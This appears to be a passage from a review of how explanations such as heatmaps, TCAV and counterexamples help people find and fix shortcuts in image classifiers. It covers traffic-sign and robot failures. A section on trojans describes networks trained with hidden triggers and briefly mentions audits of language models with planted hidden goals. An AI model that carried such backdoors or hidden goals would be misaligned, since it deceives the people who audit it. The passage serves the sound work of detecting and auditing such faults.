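Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, collected yes-or-no answers, which take much less work than outlining regions in thousands of images. They recruited 5,893 people online to judge a classifier's heatmaps and image patches that represented its internal units. One task used photographs of birds, in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Two people saw each training image with its heatmap and answered whether the strong highlight was mainly on the bird. If both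 said no, further training penalized the network for highlighting the same region again. If both said yes, it penalized the network for highlighting anything outside that region. The researchers did not use images on which the two disagreed.

They compared this method, called CRAYON, with several that use drawn masks or boxes. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, such as water birds on land. The second task was to recognise smiles in photographs where most smiling people had black hair and most people who weren't smiling had blond hair.

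| Method | Feedback | Worst-group accuracy, birds | Worst-group accuracy, smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | None | 28% | 33% |
| More training on labels | None | 22% | 38% |
| Right for the right reasons | Mask of irrelevant pixels | 54% | 42% |
| GradMask | Mask of relevant pixels | 58% | 8% |
| Bounding Box | Box around the relevant part | 66% | 33% |
| CRAYON, heatmaps only | Yes or no | 72% | 83% |

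The comparison comes from the paper that introduced CRAYON, so it calls for some caution, although the other methods were given accurate masks from the datasets or from a program, while CRAYON relied on crowdworkers. The paper suggests that the other methods did worse because a drawn mask marks each pixel as either relevant or irrelevant, while a heatmap shows degrees of relevance. On the smile task, the masks also covered the eyes and mouth so tightly that GradMask seems to have left the network unable to recognise a face. CRAYON did nearly as well with answers for about a tenth of the bird photographs as with answers for all of them.

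### Corrections in words

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lets people describe the fault in a phrase, without a heatmap. Its web program shows photographs of one class in two columns, those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The user then completes a sentence about what the misclassified ones contain. A user comparing photographs of land birds might write "water".

A second model, CLIP, then scores how well each photograph matches the phrase. The program splits the photographs at a threshold score and shows the user how well the split separates errors from correct answers, so she can try another phrase if needed. Once she is satisfied, the program splits the training photographs of that class in the same way and retrains the classifier's last layer to minimize the loss on whichever group has the higher loss. If relying on water lowers the loss on one group but raises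 it on the other, the classifier does best by ignoring water.

Twenty-six people without expertise in machine learning used the program for an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. With each participant's best phrase, worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset averaged 69.8 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for the best result from training on labels alone. On a second task, recognising blond hair, the figures were 83.6 and 65.8 per cent.

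These averages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers picked each person's best phrase by measuring the worst-group accuracy it produced, which takes labels that a real user would not have. Participants also entered many phrases that didn't describe the fault, such as "eyes" and "wings" for the birds. Average accuracy on the birds fell from 96 to 84 per cent, which is a serious drawback unless errors on the rare groups do much more harm than other errors.

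The researchers also used the program themselves on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and found 31 faults that they believe nobody had reported. For example, a standard classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed those on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult photographs from 21.1 to 28.7 per cent and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The classifier still got most of the difficult photographs wrong, so the researchers had found these faults but only partly fixed them.

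### Wrong reasons and right ones

A penalty on the agar stops a network from relying on that shortcut but not from learning others. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue that this is why methods like that of Ross and colleagues do little better than training on labels alone. They add that heatmaps can misrepresent what a network uses, and that the penalty and the ordinary loss can push its weights in opposite directions, which slows learning or leads to a poor solution. If developers already know the shortcut, Tao and Shokri consider it simpler and more effective to remove it from the data.

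The leaf classifier shows how the first problem could arise. After spraying the plants, the researchers kept them in plastic bags for 48 hours to keep the air at full humidity. If the healthy plants skipped this step and the humidity changed the leaves, a network could detect that change while its heatmap still highlighted only the leaf. The corrected network still recognised infected leaves without visible spots, so it may have found an early sign of disease or another shortcut.

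Tao and Shokri propose that reviewers mark the part of the image that justifies the label. In one of their tasks, two species of blue bird differ visibly only in beak size, so the reviewer marks the beak. Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, the network learns from the labels as usual. In the second, it processes a copy of the image with everything but the beak blanked out, and an added layer learns to make the features of the whole image resemble those of the beak alone.

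The researchers trained 30 networks in each condition, on the birds and on simple drawings. Networks trained with Ross and colleagues' penalty rarely did better than those trained on labels alone. To check what the networks had learned, the researchers trained them to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round ones, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. After 100 training drawings, networks trained on labels alone scored 62 per cent, those with the penalty 61 per cent, and those with the new method 81 per cent. With 1,000 drawings, the gap narrowed, and the scores were 85, 82 and 92 per cent.

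Tao and Shokri cite a 2022 comparison by Friedrich and colleagues as further evidence that such methods often do no better than training on labels alone, and sometimes do worse. The bird and smile results for CRAYON are more favourable, and the same penalty nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on the birds. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The bird photographs contain a strong shortcut that the mask covers, whereas most of Tao and Shokri's tests had very little training data and no planted shortcut, so a penalty on wrong reasons had little to correct. Their networks were also small, with three or four layers.

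The CRAYON experiments support the idea that a network learns more from right reasons than from wrong ones. When Lee, Payani and Chau used only the "no" answers, which steer the network away from a region, worst-group accuracy on the birds was 47 per cent. It was 67 per cent with only the "yes" answers and 72 per cent with both. Ross and colleagues had decided against rewarding sensitivity to the right regions because nobody knows in advance how large that sensitivity should be. CRAYON avoids this problem by reusing heatmaps that people have approved.

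However, a reviewer must know the right reasons to correct a classifier's reasons. Anyone can see that agar is not a symptom, but Schramowski and colleagues point out that even an expert cannot be sure what a valid explanation looks like for a leaf in the early stages of disease. In such cases, a reviewer can only rule out wrong explanations and cannot confirm the right one.

### Edited images and their teachers

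A heatmap shows where in an image a network's evidence lies, but not what that evidence is. If a network classifies an object by its size, the heatmap will cover the object and look sensible. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a toxicity test. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.) Laboratories check whether a chemical harms fertility by counting follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in the ovaries of rats. A classifier had to separate resting follicles from growing ones, which differ in their layers of cells. Growing follicles are also usually larger, and the classifier relied on size instead.

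The method replaces the heatmap with an edited image. For each training image, a generative model searches for a small, realistic change that would flip the classifier's answer. A teacher compares the two versions and decides whether the change altered what defines the class. If the follicle has only grown bigger, the teacher rejects the change, and the edited image is added to the training data under its original label. If the cell layers have changed, it is added under the new label. The classifier is then retrained and the cycle repeats. Unlike in CAIPI, the teacher does not have to mark anything or name the shortcut, because the edit shows it. The share of edits that the teacher accepts indicates when to stop.

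On the follicles, accuracy averaged over large and small examples of both types rose from 65.9 to 83.9 per cent, compared with 79.8 for the best competing method. The new method also ranked first on three of four other datasets and second on the fourth, a set of tissue slides where a model could infer the answer from each hospital's scanner and staining. On those slides the researchers also tested a large pretrained pathology model, a newer kind of system than the networks in the earlier studies. It had the same weakness, and the correction raised its accuracy from 70.6 to 75.2 per cent, compared with a gain of 23 points for a network trained from scratch.

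The method depends heavily on the quality of the edits. When an older image generator replaced the new one, accuracy on the tissue slides did not improve, and with two others it fell.

How well the correction works also depends on the teacher. In most of the experiments the teacher was an "oracle", a second model trained on data without the shortcut, but anyone who had such a model could use it in place of the faulty one. Bender and colleagues compared kinds of teacher on one artificial dataset. The classifier had to judge the brightness of a square but relied on the background instead. The oracle improved the classifier most. The classifier also improved with a person who looked at each pair of images and accepted or rejected the edit, and with a program that checked whether the edit fell inside the square. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the extra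 images alone had not produced the gains, and careless feedback can leave a model worse than no feedback. The person's task was easy, since anyone can see whether a square or its background has changed. The comparison did not include judging the cell layers of a follicle, which takes training.

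## Tests with planted faults: do explanations let people find the problem?

The researchers who found the agar shortcut in the leaf classifier and the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model had reason to expect a fault before they looked at the explanations. Such cases show that an explanation can confirm a suspicion, but not how often reviewers miss unsuspected faults, because nobody can count the faults that stay hidden.

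To test whether explanations help people find faults, researchers train a model on data they have deliberately spoiled and check that it has learned the fault. They then show its explanations to people who don't know what is wrong, and record how many reject the model or identify the fault. Some participants review a sound model instead, so researchers can see whether people can tell the two apart or are suspicious of everything. Others get a hint about the fault, so researchers can see whether explanations help people discover a fault or only confirm one they already suspect.

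### Four faults in an animal classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault. For the first, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was against a sky and every dog was in a bamboo forest. When they gave it the backgrounds without the animals, it still sorted sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the backgrounds. The other faults were wrong labels on 10 per cent of the training pictures, random numbers in place of some of a trained network's weights, and test pictures unlike anything in the training data.

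The researchers first compared 15 heatmap methods by computer. Most heatmaps marked the background when the network relied on it, but they were much less useful for the other faults. The heatmap of a mislabelled picture looked nearly the same whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one. Several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced almost the same heatmap after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers. These heatmaps cannot be faithful, because they look almost the same for a working network and a broken one.

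Next, 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the network's labels and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The study used three heatmap methods, and the median ratings included these:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
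|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training pictures | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected the network with random weights and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. But most cited the wrong labels as their reason, and a person who knows dogs can spot those without a heatmap.

A shortcut is harder to spot because the network can give the right label for the wrong reason. Most participants who reviewed the network with the shortcut did report that the heatmap failed to highlight the part they expected, and with two of the three methods the median rating was two points lower than for the sound network. These results are better than the paper's summary, according to which people failed to identify defective models from heatmaps. But opinions varied widely, and some participants still recommended the network. No group saw labels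 alone, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help an engineer find a shortcut she doesn't know about in a finished model. A model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, for instance, might rely on a tag that one hospital prints on its pictures. The researchers planted shortcuts in models that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. One hand model sorted children by stage of growth, and every training picture of a child just before puberty carried a hospital's tag. In other versions, the shortcut was a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

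The researchers measured each model's reliance on the shortcut with a "spurious score":

spurious score = pictures that move into the tagged class when the tag is added / pictures the model had placed in other classes

If a model places 500 untagged X-rays outside the pre-puberty group, and pasting the tag onto them moves 450 into that group, its score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1.

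They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal. They used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. These are the results for the X-rays of hands:

| Heatmap method | Tag, faulty model | Tag, sound model | Blur, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
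| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they marked it only somewhat less clearly when the model ignored it. They barely marked the blur.

The engineer might also see only pictures without the tag. For these pictures, the heatmaps of the faulty and sound hand models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal an unknown tag. But they class a similarity below 0.4 as weak, so three of the methods did produce different heatmaps for the faulty model. This difference would hardly help the engineer, who has no sound model for comparison and cannot see a tag in a heatmap of a picture without one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations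 may still be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts and proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of every type, but a person may not notice a difference that a program can measure.

The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. In one, TCAV, a reviewer collects pictures that share a concept, such as floppy ears or a hospital tag. The program finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates these from other pictures, then calculates how sensitive a class's score is to a step in that direction. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected all but the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound models. A reviewer who uses TCAV therefore has to think of testing for a fault like the tag in order to find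 it.

The other kind ranks training pictures by their influence on an output. A reviewer can find the tag this way if she picks a tagged picture and notices that the most influential training pictures carry tags too. A common check on such rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures from the same class as the picture under review. This share rose in the faulty models, so the check could increase a reviewer's confidence in a faulty model.

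Finally, 200 people rated models that classified dog breeds, on the same five-point scale as before. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
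|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations rated the faulty model 3, while people who saw only labels rated it 4. The explanations made people doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Those who saw influential training pictures also rated the sound model 3, so their doubts had little to do with the fault. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Even their low ratings may overstate how well they understood the problem, because people could rate the model low without correctly naming the fault.

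### Checking a fault that someone suspects

A method that misses unknown faults might still be useful for checking known ones. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using explanations this way if the suspected signal is visible. For example, to check whether a model relies on a tag, a reviewer should choose pictures that contain the tag and make heatmaps for the class it is thought to indicate.

Their data support this advice for TCAV but much less for heatmaps. People who saw heatmaps rated the faulty model no lower after a warning than without one. The false alarms may explain this. In the photographs of dogs, one method's heatmaps matched the ideal picture of the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). So a reviewer who suspects a tag and sees it highlighted has learned very little. The leaf researchers had better evidence because they also measured the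 light from the agar and changed the background.

The spurious score is a simpler way to check for a known fault. A reviewer who suspects a tag can paste it onto pictures and count how many of the model's answers change, without using an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which models were faulty. Explanations are probably more useful when the suspected feature is hard to add or remove, such as the angle of an X-ray. TCAV, for example, needs only pictures that have the feature.

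Either way, auditors need a reason to suspect a particular fault. Some shortcuts are common enough that auditors could keep a list of them and test every new model for each one. The list would include hospital tags, image backgrounds and scanner type, which one model for hip fractures had learned to use. These tests would catch known kinds of fault in new models but miss new kinds.

The value of explanations also depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. They worked on the principle that a person who understands a model can predict what it will do. The benefit of a given heatmap method varied widely between scenarios. The researchers concluded that refining heatmaps would not be enough, and that people also need other kinds of information.

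### Building a picture that sets off the fault

A heatmap can reveal a hidden trigger only if the reviewer has a picture that contains it. Feature-synthesis tools avoid this problem by generating a new picture that makes the network behave in a chosen way. If a network labels any picture containing a fork "cicada", a tool that searches for the picture most likely to get that label may generate something like a fork.

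*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested whether explanations can reveal trojans, which are faults deliberately trained into a network so that a trigger changes its answer. The researchers planted 12 trojans of three types. Sixteen heatmap and related methods struggled to reveal them, even with access to pictures that contained the triggers. Seven existing synthesis tools did better. The researchers added two new ones based on the most successful technique, but still saw much room for improvement.

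*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that crowdworkers in this benchmark identified the trigger from a list of eight options 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. One entry in the competition then set a new record. These figures probably overstate how well the tools would work in a real audit, where no list is sure to contain the answer. Entrants could also search for four secret triggers by any method they liked, which was closer to a real audit. One was a spoon that could make the network answer "lawn mower". The organisers acknowledge that many real faults are unlike trojans and regard the benchmark as a basic sanity check. Researchers have also run similar open-ended searches on language models with planted hidden goals.

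### Practitioners with several tools

The participants in these experiments mostly looked at what the researchers gave them, whereas people who debug models for a living can follow up a hunch. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, interviewed practitioners who build image classifiers and found that none used the automatic debugging methods in the research literature. The practitioners typically formed a hypothesis from one picture and checked it on others. For example, if a model seemed to recognise a woodpecker by the cactus it was sitting on, they looked for more pictures of woodpeckers, with and without cactuses.

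The researchers built a program to support this way of working. It combines heatmaps with written summaries of what the model relies on across many pictures. Users can also compare classes and search for particular concepts. In 18 sessions with practitioners, two-thirds identified bugs. They used several types of explanation in no standard order.

This is more encouraging than the ratings of the dog classifiers, perhaps because the practitioners could turn a vague suspicion into a specific query to the program. But 18 people is a small sample, and all of them knew their task was to look for bugs. Some also misread the explanations and identified the wrong bugs, which Balayn and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Heatmaps that highlight parts of the image for sound and faulty models alike could easily encourage this bias.

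### The order in which mistakes appear

What reviewers see first can also mislead them. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's correct answers early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw its errors early underestimated it. If the same happened during debugging, the quality of the corrections would depend on the order of the pictures.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested this on 713 people in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025). They argued that the earlier study showed little about debugging, because its participants chose what to inspect and could not correct the system. In the new study, participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, so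 the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 pictures, and the box was right in 60 per cent of them. Most of the errors came in the first half for one group and in the second half for another, while a third group saw them evenly spread. The researchers scored feedback by how much of the real face lay inside the participant's final box. The average was 76 per cent in the first two groups and 75 per cent in the third.

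The order of the errors made a small difference when the face was hard to find and the classifier's box was in the wrong place. In those cases, participants' boxes overlapped the classifier's by an average of 19 per cent in the group that saw most errors early, and by 24 per cent in the other two groups. Seeing errors early seems to have made people slightly less willing to follow the classifier. People were apparently unaware of this, since all three groups gave the classifier almost identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

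In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 pictures each, separated by a five-second pause in which the classifier was supposedly learning from their feedback. In the first session, the classifier was right 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on the group. In the second session, which was the same for everyone, all three groups scored 78 per cent, and their earlier experience had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the classifier.

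Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are no serious obstacle to this kind of debugging. One of them, Stefano Teso, helped develop the approach under test, but the data support the conclusion for this task. An auditor can also remove most of the risk within a session by shuffling the pictures. The difficulty of the pictures mattered far more than their order. In the first experiment, scores fell from 88 per cent on easy pictures to 62 per cent on hard ones. Everyone knows what a face looks like, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a reviewer would judge a symptom or a shortcut she has never seen.

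### Trust after giving feedback

Correcting a model can also change what reviewers think of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 90 pictures with boxes around supposed faces to 153 people. One group corrected the boxes and believed the system would learn from this after each round of 30. The other group only marked each answer as right or wrong, and believed the researchers would look at their responses later. The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance. Every participant saw 18 errors, but the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent for some, fell from 90 to 70 for others, and stayed at 80 for the rest.

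People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 4 to 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them. Such distrust can be dangerous, and they cite a case in which train operators switched off alarms they didn't trust, and accidents increased.

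The two groups differed in what they did and in what they believed would happen to their answers. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested these differences separately. The study kept the earlier data from two groups that had seen constant accuracy and added two new groups, for a total of 107 people. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their trust did not differ significantly. The paper's abstract still states that feedback lowered both perceived accuracy and trust, which the new analysis does not confirm.

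Two further experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and displayed the five words that had counted most. The researchers had planted a fault by reversing the evidence from "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so these words counted towards history. Some participants corrected the list of words, some only corrected the label and rated the words, and some gave no feedback that they expected the program to use. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy among either the 144 crowdworkers in one experiment or the 94 students in the other. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels less like correcting a machine's mistakes. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis.

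These experiments measured people's opinions of the program, not whether anyone noticed the three reversed words. The program never learned, and it was right 80 per cent of the time in every round. Yet participants in both experiments thought it more accurate in the last round than in the first, and the students also found its choice of words more relevant. Even participants who had no reason to think the program was learning believed it had improved. A reviewer who thinks her corrections have worked therefore still needs to test the model.

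## Failure tolerance: traffic signs, a household robot and a text filter

The models in the earlier sections mostly received undamaged inputs but relied on the wrong part of them. A system can also fail because its input is damaged, for example when a stone cracks the lens of a car's camera. Engineers can measure failure tolerance by damaging inputs on purpose and counting the errors that follow. An explanation is useful if it helps someone make those errors rarer or less harmful.

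*Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2022) used accuracy tests to identify the classifier that performed best with a faulty camera, then used heatmaps to suggest a possible reason for its lead. Baker and Xiang, who cite the study as an example, instead say that the heatmaps supported safe driving by helping to identify that classifier.

### Thirteen camera faults

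The list of faults comes from *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020). Ceccarelli and Secci went through each part of a camera, from the lens to the image processor, and worked out how it could fail and how that would change the picture. Engineers who use this procedure normally rank the failures by likelihood and severity, but they had no data to rank them with. Tests based on their list can therefore measure how badly a cracked lens affects recognition, but not how often lenses crack.

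Atif and colleagues simulated 13 faults in 103 variants, including 36 patterns of dirt, 15 broken lenses, eight levels of brightness and four coatings of ice. They applied every variant to public collections of German, Italian and Belgian traffic sign pictures. They had sorted the signs into nine broad classes by shape, colour and content, so a correct answer doesn't always identify the exact sign. They tested three networks: AlexNet, an eight-layer network that became famous in 2012, and two much deeper ones, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2. All three were trained only on undamaged pictures.

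On undamaged pictures, the best network classified 99.72 per cent of the Belgian signs correctly, 99.35 per cent of the German ones and 96.03 per cent of the Italian ones. Almost every fault lowered these figures. Bands of lines across the picture, for instance, lowered the best network's accuracy on the German signs by 3.09 to 4.69 percentage points, depending on the variant. Broken lenses, ice, noise and extreme brightness lowered accuracy the most, although some pictures were so dark or so pale that a person might not have recognised the sign either. AlexNet was the most accurate of the three networks under those four faults and in rain. InceptionV3 was never the most accurate on the German signs when the camera was faulty.

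The largest improvement in this study came from combining three pictures of a sign at a time, since a car takes many as it approaches. For each picture, the classifier produces a list of probabilities, one for each class. A second program then finds the training sequences with the most similar lists and adopts their majority label. This raised accuracy on the German signs to 100 per cent under six faults, including blur, dirt, condensation and dead pixels.

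In the Belgian collection, three cameras had photographed each sign at the same moment. Combining the three pictures helped little under the four most damaging faults, perhaps because the researchers had applied the same fault to all three. A car with one broken camera and two good ones might do better.

### Why AlexNet did better

To find out why the networks differed, Atif and colleagues used LIME to mark the most influential areas of selected pictures. The areas that most influenced AlexNet were spread over the sign, while InceptionV3's were concentrated in one place. They concluded that this was "most likely" the reason InceptionV3 was the least robust, since a scratch could cover the area it depended on. Baker and Xiang rightly call this explanation a hypothesis.

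Using evidence scattered across a sign doesn't always make a network more tolerant of dirt. Suppose one network takes 80 per cent of its evidence from one quarter of the sign and the rest evenly from the other three, while a second takes 25 per cent from each quarter. If dirt covers one quarter at random, both networks lose 25 per cent of their evidence on average. If a network needs half its evidence to recognise the sign, the first fails one time in four and the second never fails. But if it needs 80 per cent, the first still fails one time in four and the second fails every time.

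The hypothesis also leaves much of the result unexplained. AlexNet led under noise and wrong brightness too, but these faults alter the whole picture, so relying on scattered areas offers no obvious protection against them. MobileNetV2 also relied on a few adjacent areas, but it did better than InceptionV3 on the German signs and worse on the Italian and Belgian ones. Differences in the networks' depth or design could also account for AlexNet's lead.

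The researchers could have tested the hypothesis by covering the areas that LIME marked in one set of pictures and equally large unmarked areas in another. If the hypothesis is right, InceptionV3 should lose far more accuracy than AlexNet on the first set but not on the second. *Evaluating the Reliability of CNN Models on Classifying Traffic and Road Signs* (2023) notes that LIME has a reputation for instability, but found that repeated runs on sample pictures gave similar results. Stable results would not replace the test, because an explanation can be repeatable and still mark areas that didn't cause the output.

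### Training on damaged pictures

The same team then changed the networks themselves. Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, retrained all three on the original pictures together with all 103 damaged versions of each. Even on undamaged test pictures, the best network now made fewer errors:

| Signs | Undamaged test pictures | Errors before retraining | Errors after retraining |
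|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12,570 | 82 | 0 |
| Italian | 1,159 | 46 | 9 |
| Belgian | 2,505 | 7 | 3 |

The gains on damaged pictures were larger. Adding only dirty pictures to the training data raised MobileNetV2's lowest accuracy on dirty Italian signs from 74 to 96 per cent. After the full retraining, accuracy was close to 100 per cent under most faults, but it fell to 89.4 per cent under one coating of ice on the Italian signs.

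These results probably overstate how well the networks would handle new damage. The test pictures were new, but they had the same 103 kinds of damage as the training pictures, including the same images of dirt and cracks. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained 13 versions of MobileNetV2, each on undamaged pictures plus one fault. For 12 of the 13 faults, the version trained on that fault handled it best, so training on one fault only partly protects against others. The retrained networks were also trained on 104 times as many pictures as the original ones over the same number of passes through the data, so longer training may explain some of the improvement on undamaged signs.

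Retraining also ended AlexNet's lead. AlexNet improved only a little, and MobileNetV2 was now the most accurate network on every set of Italian signs and for ten of the 13 faults on the German signs. An engineer who had chosen AlexNet because its evidence was scattered would have kept the network that improved least with retraining.

The new heatmaps don't fit the earlier hypothesis well. Atif and colleagues ran LIME on four undamaged Italian signs that the original MobileNetV2 had misread and the retrained one had read correctly. The original network drew weak evidence from many parts of the picture, while the retrained one drew strong evidence from a few. The researchers now attributed the improvement to the use of fewer features. Both findings can be true, because the first compared different networks under faults and the second compared two versions of one network on undamaged pictures.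 But the second rests on only four pictures, chosen because the original network had failed on them. A network that doesn't recognise a sign may well show weak, scattered evidence whatever the cause.

Neither study's improvement came from a heatmap. The researchers took the training pictures from the catalogue of camera faults and used LIME only after they had the results.

Both studies simulated the damage on a computer. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a newer training method on a real sign, but the problem was sabotage rather than a broken camera. The researchers attached two printed bars to a speed-limit sign, covering about 19 per cent of it, and photographed it from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres. Across four networks, ordinary training gave 6 correct answers out of 16 and the new method gave 12.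 A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers the longest distance in a third of a second, so a useful system would have to recognise the sign from much further away.

### Less harmful errors

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, regardless of the harm it causes. Atif points out in a doctoral thesis, *Robust Recognition of Objects in the Safety Critical Systems* (2023), that a car that mistakes a stop sign for an information sign is in much more danger than one that makes the opposite mistake.

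Explanations can help people find the conditions behind the more dangerous errors. *VATLD* (2020) describes a program that groups a traffic-light detector's results by visual traits. Its display showed that the detector was less robust on red lights, where errors are more dangerous, than on green ones. Driving experts selected the weakest results, ranked the traits that set them apart, and found dark, ambiguous pictures of lights that were far away, in shadow or partly hidden. Engineers can use such a finding to decide which pictures to collect, whereas a heatmap of one misread sign gives them little guidance.

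A system can also avoid a harmful error by declining to answer. Atif added a program that inspects each picture first and alerts the user if the damage is too severe for the classifier. Combining this with retraining worked better than retraining alone, but the system no longer gave an answer for every sign. Atif, Zoppi and colleagues found the same trade-off in *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Their detectors discarded a large share of the pictures the classifier would have misread, along with some it would have read correctly.

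The thesis combines accuracy with availability, the share of pictures for which the system gives an answer, in a single score:

score = 2 × accuracy × availability / (accuracy + availability)

Suppose a system with a detector answers for 90 of every 100 signs and is right 99 per cent of the time when it answers. It scores 0.943. A system without a detector that answers for every sign and is right 95 per cent of the time scores higher, at 0.974, although it misreads five signs in every hundred and the first system misreads about one. Atif weights accuracy and availability equally, but a safety auditor would usually want to give errors more weight, unless a missing answer is just as dangerous as a wrong one.

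### A household robot that gets stuck

Baker and Xiang imagine a car that speeds up at a new sign and shows the driver the regions of the sign that led to its decision. If the car has misread the sign, the driver corrects the speed for that journey and reports the error to the manufacturer, which could then correct the car's software.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied the first kind of correction with a robot that picks up and moves objects in a home. When such a robot gets stuck, the person nearby is seldom an engineer. The researchers wrote four kinds of explanation by hand and compared them with giving no explanation. An action explanation names the step that failed, and a context explanation adds the circumstances that made it fail. Each came with or without a history of the steps the robot had already completed. If a robot can't pick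 up a cup, the fullest explanation might be that it reached the table and found the cup but could not grasp it because a box was in the way.

Non-experts were best at naming both the failure and a remedy when the explanation included context and history. A person who learns only that the robot could not grasp the cup has to guess whether to move the cup, the box or the robot. The researchers then trained a network to generate such explanations. In a second study, these were as effective as the handwritten ones, even in an office that was not in the training data.

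The experiment measured whether people could diagnose a failure, which is only part of correcting it. Even if someone moves the box, the robot will get stuck behind the next one. A single blocked grasp may not reveal a fault in the robot. But if a manufacturer collected explanations from many homes and found that the robot kept failing at the same step, that would be evidence of a fault worth repairing.

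Some agents act on their own explanations. Sado and colleagues describe ARTUE, a software agent that predicts the state of its surroundings after each action. When the actual state differs from the prediction, ARTUE infers a hidden cause and sets a new goal that accounts for it. Newer systems use a language model for the diagnosis. In *REFLECT* (2023), Liu, Bahety and Song turned a robot's sensor records into a written summary, asked a language model why the task had failed, and passed the answer to a planner that worked out a correction. In *AHA* (2024), Duan and colleagues trained a model specifically to describe robot failures. Robots that used its descriptions completed tasks more often than those that used general-purpose GPT-4 models.

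These systems can correct a run quickly, and the next attempt immediately tests the diagnosis. But no reviewer checks the explanation before the robot acts on it. If the robot is carrying a knife rather than a cup, a wrong diagnosis could injure someone instead of just wasting time.

### Injuries that a filter missed

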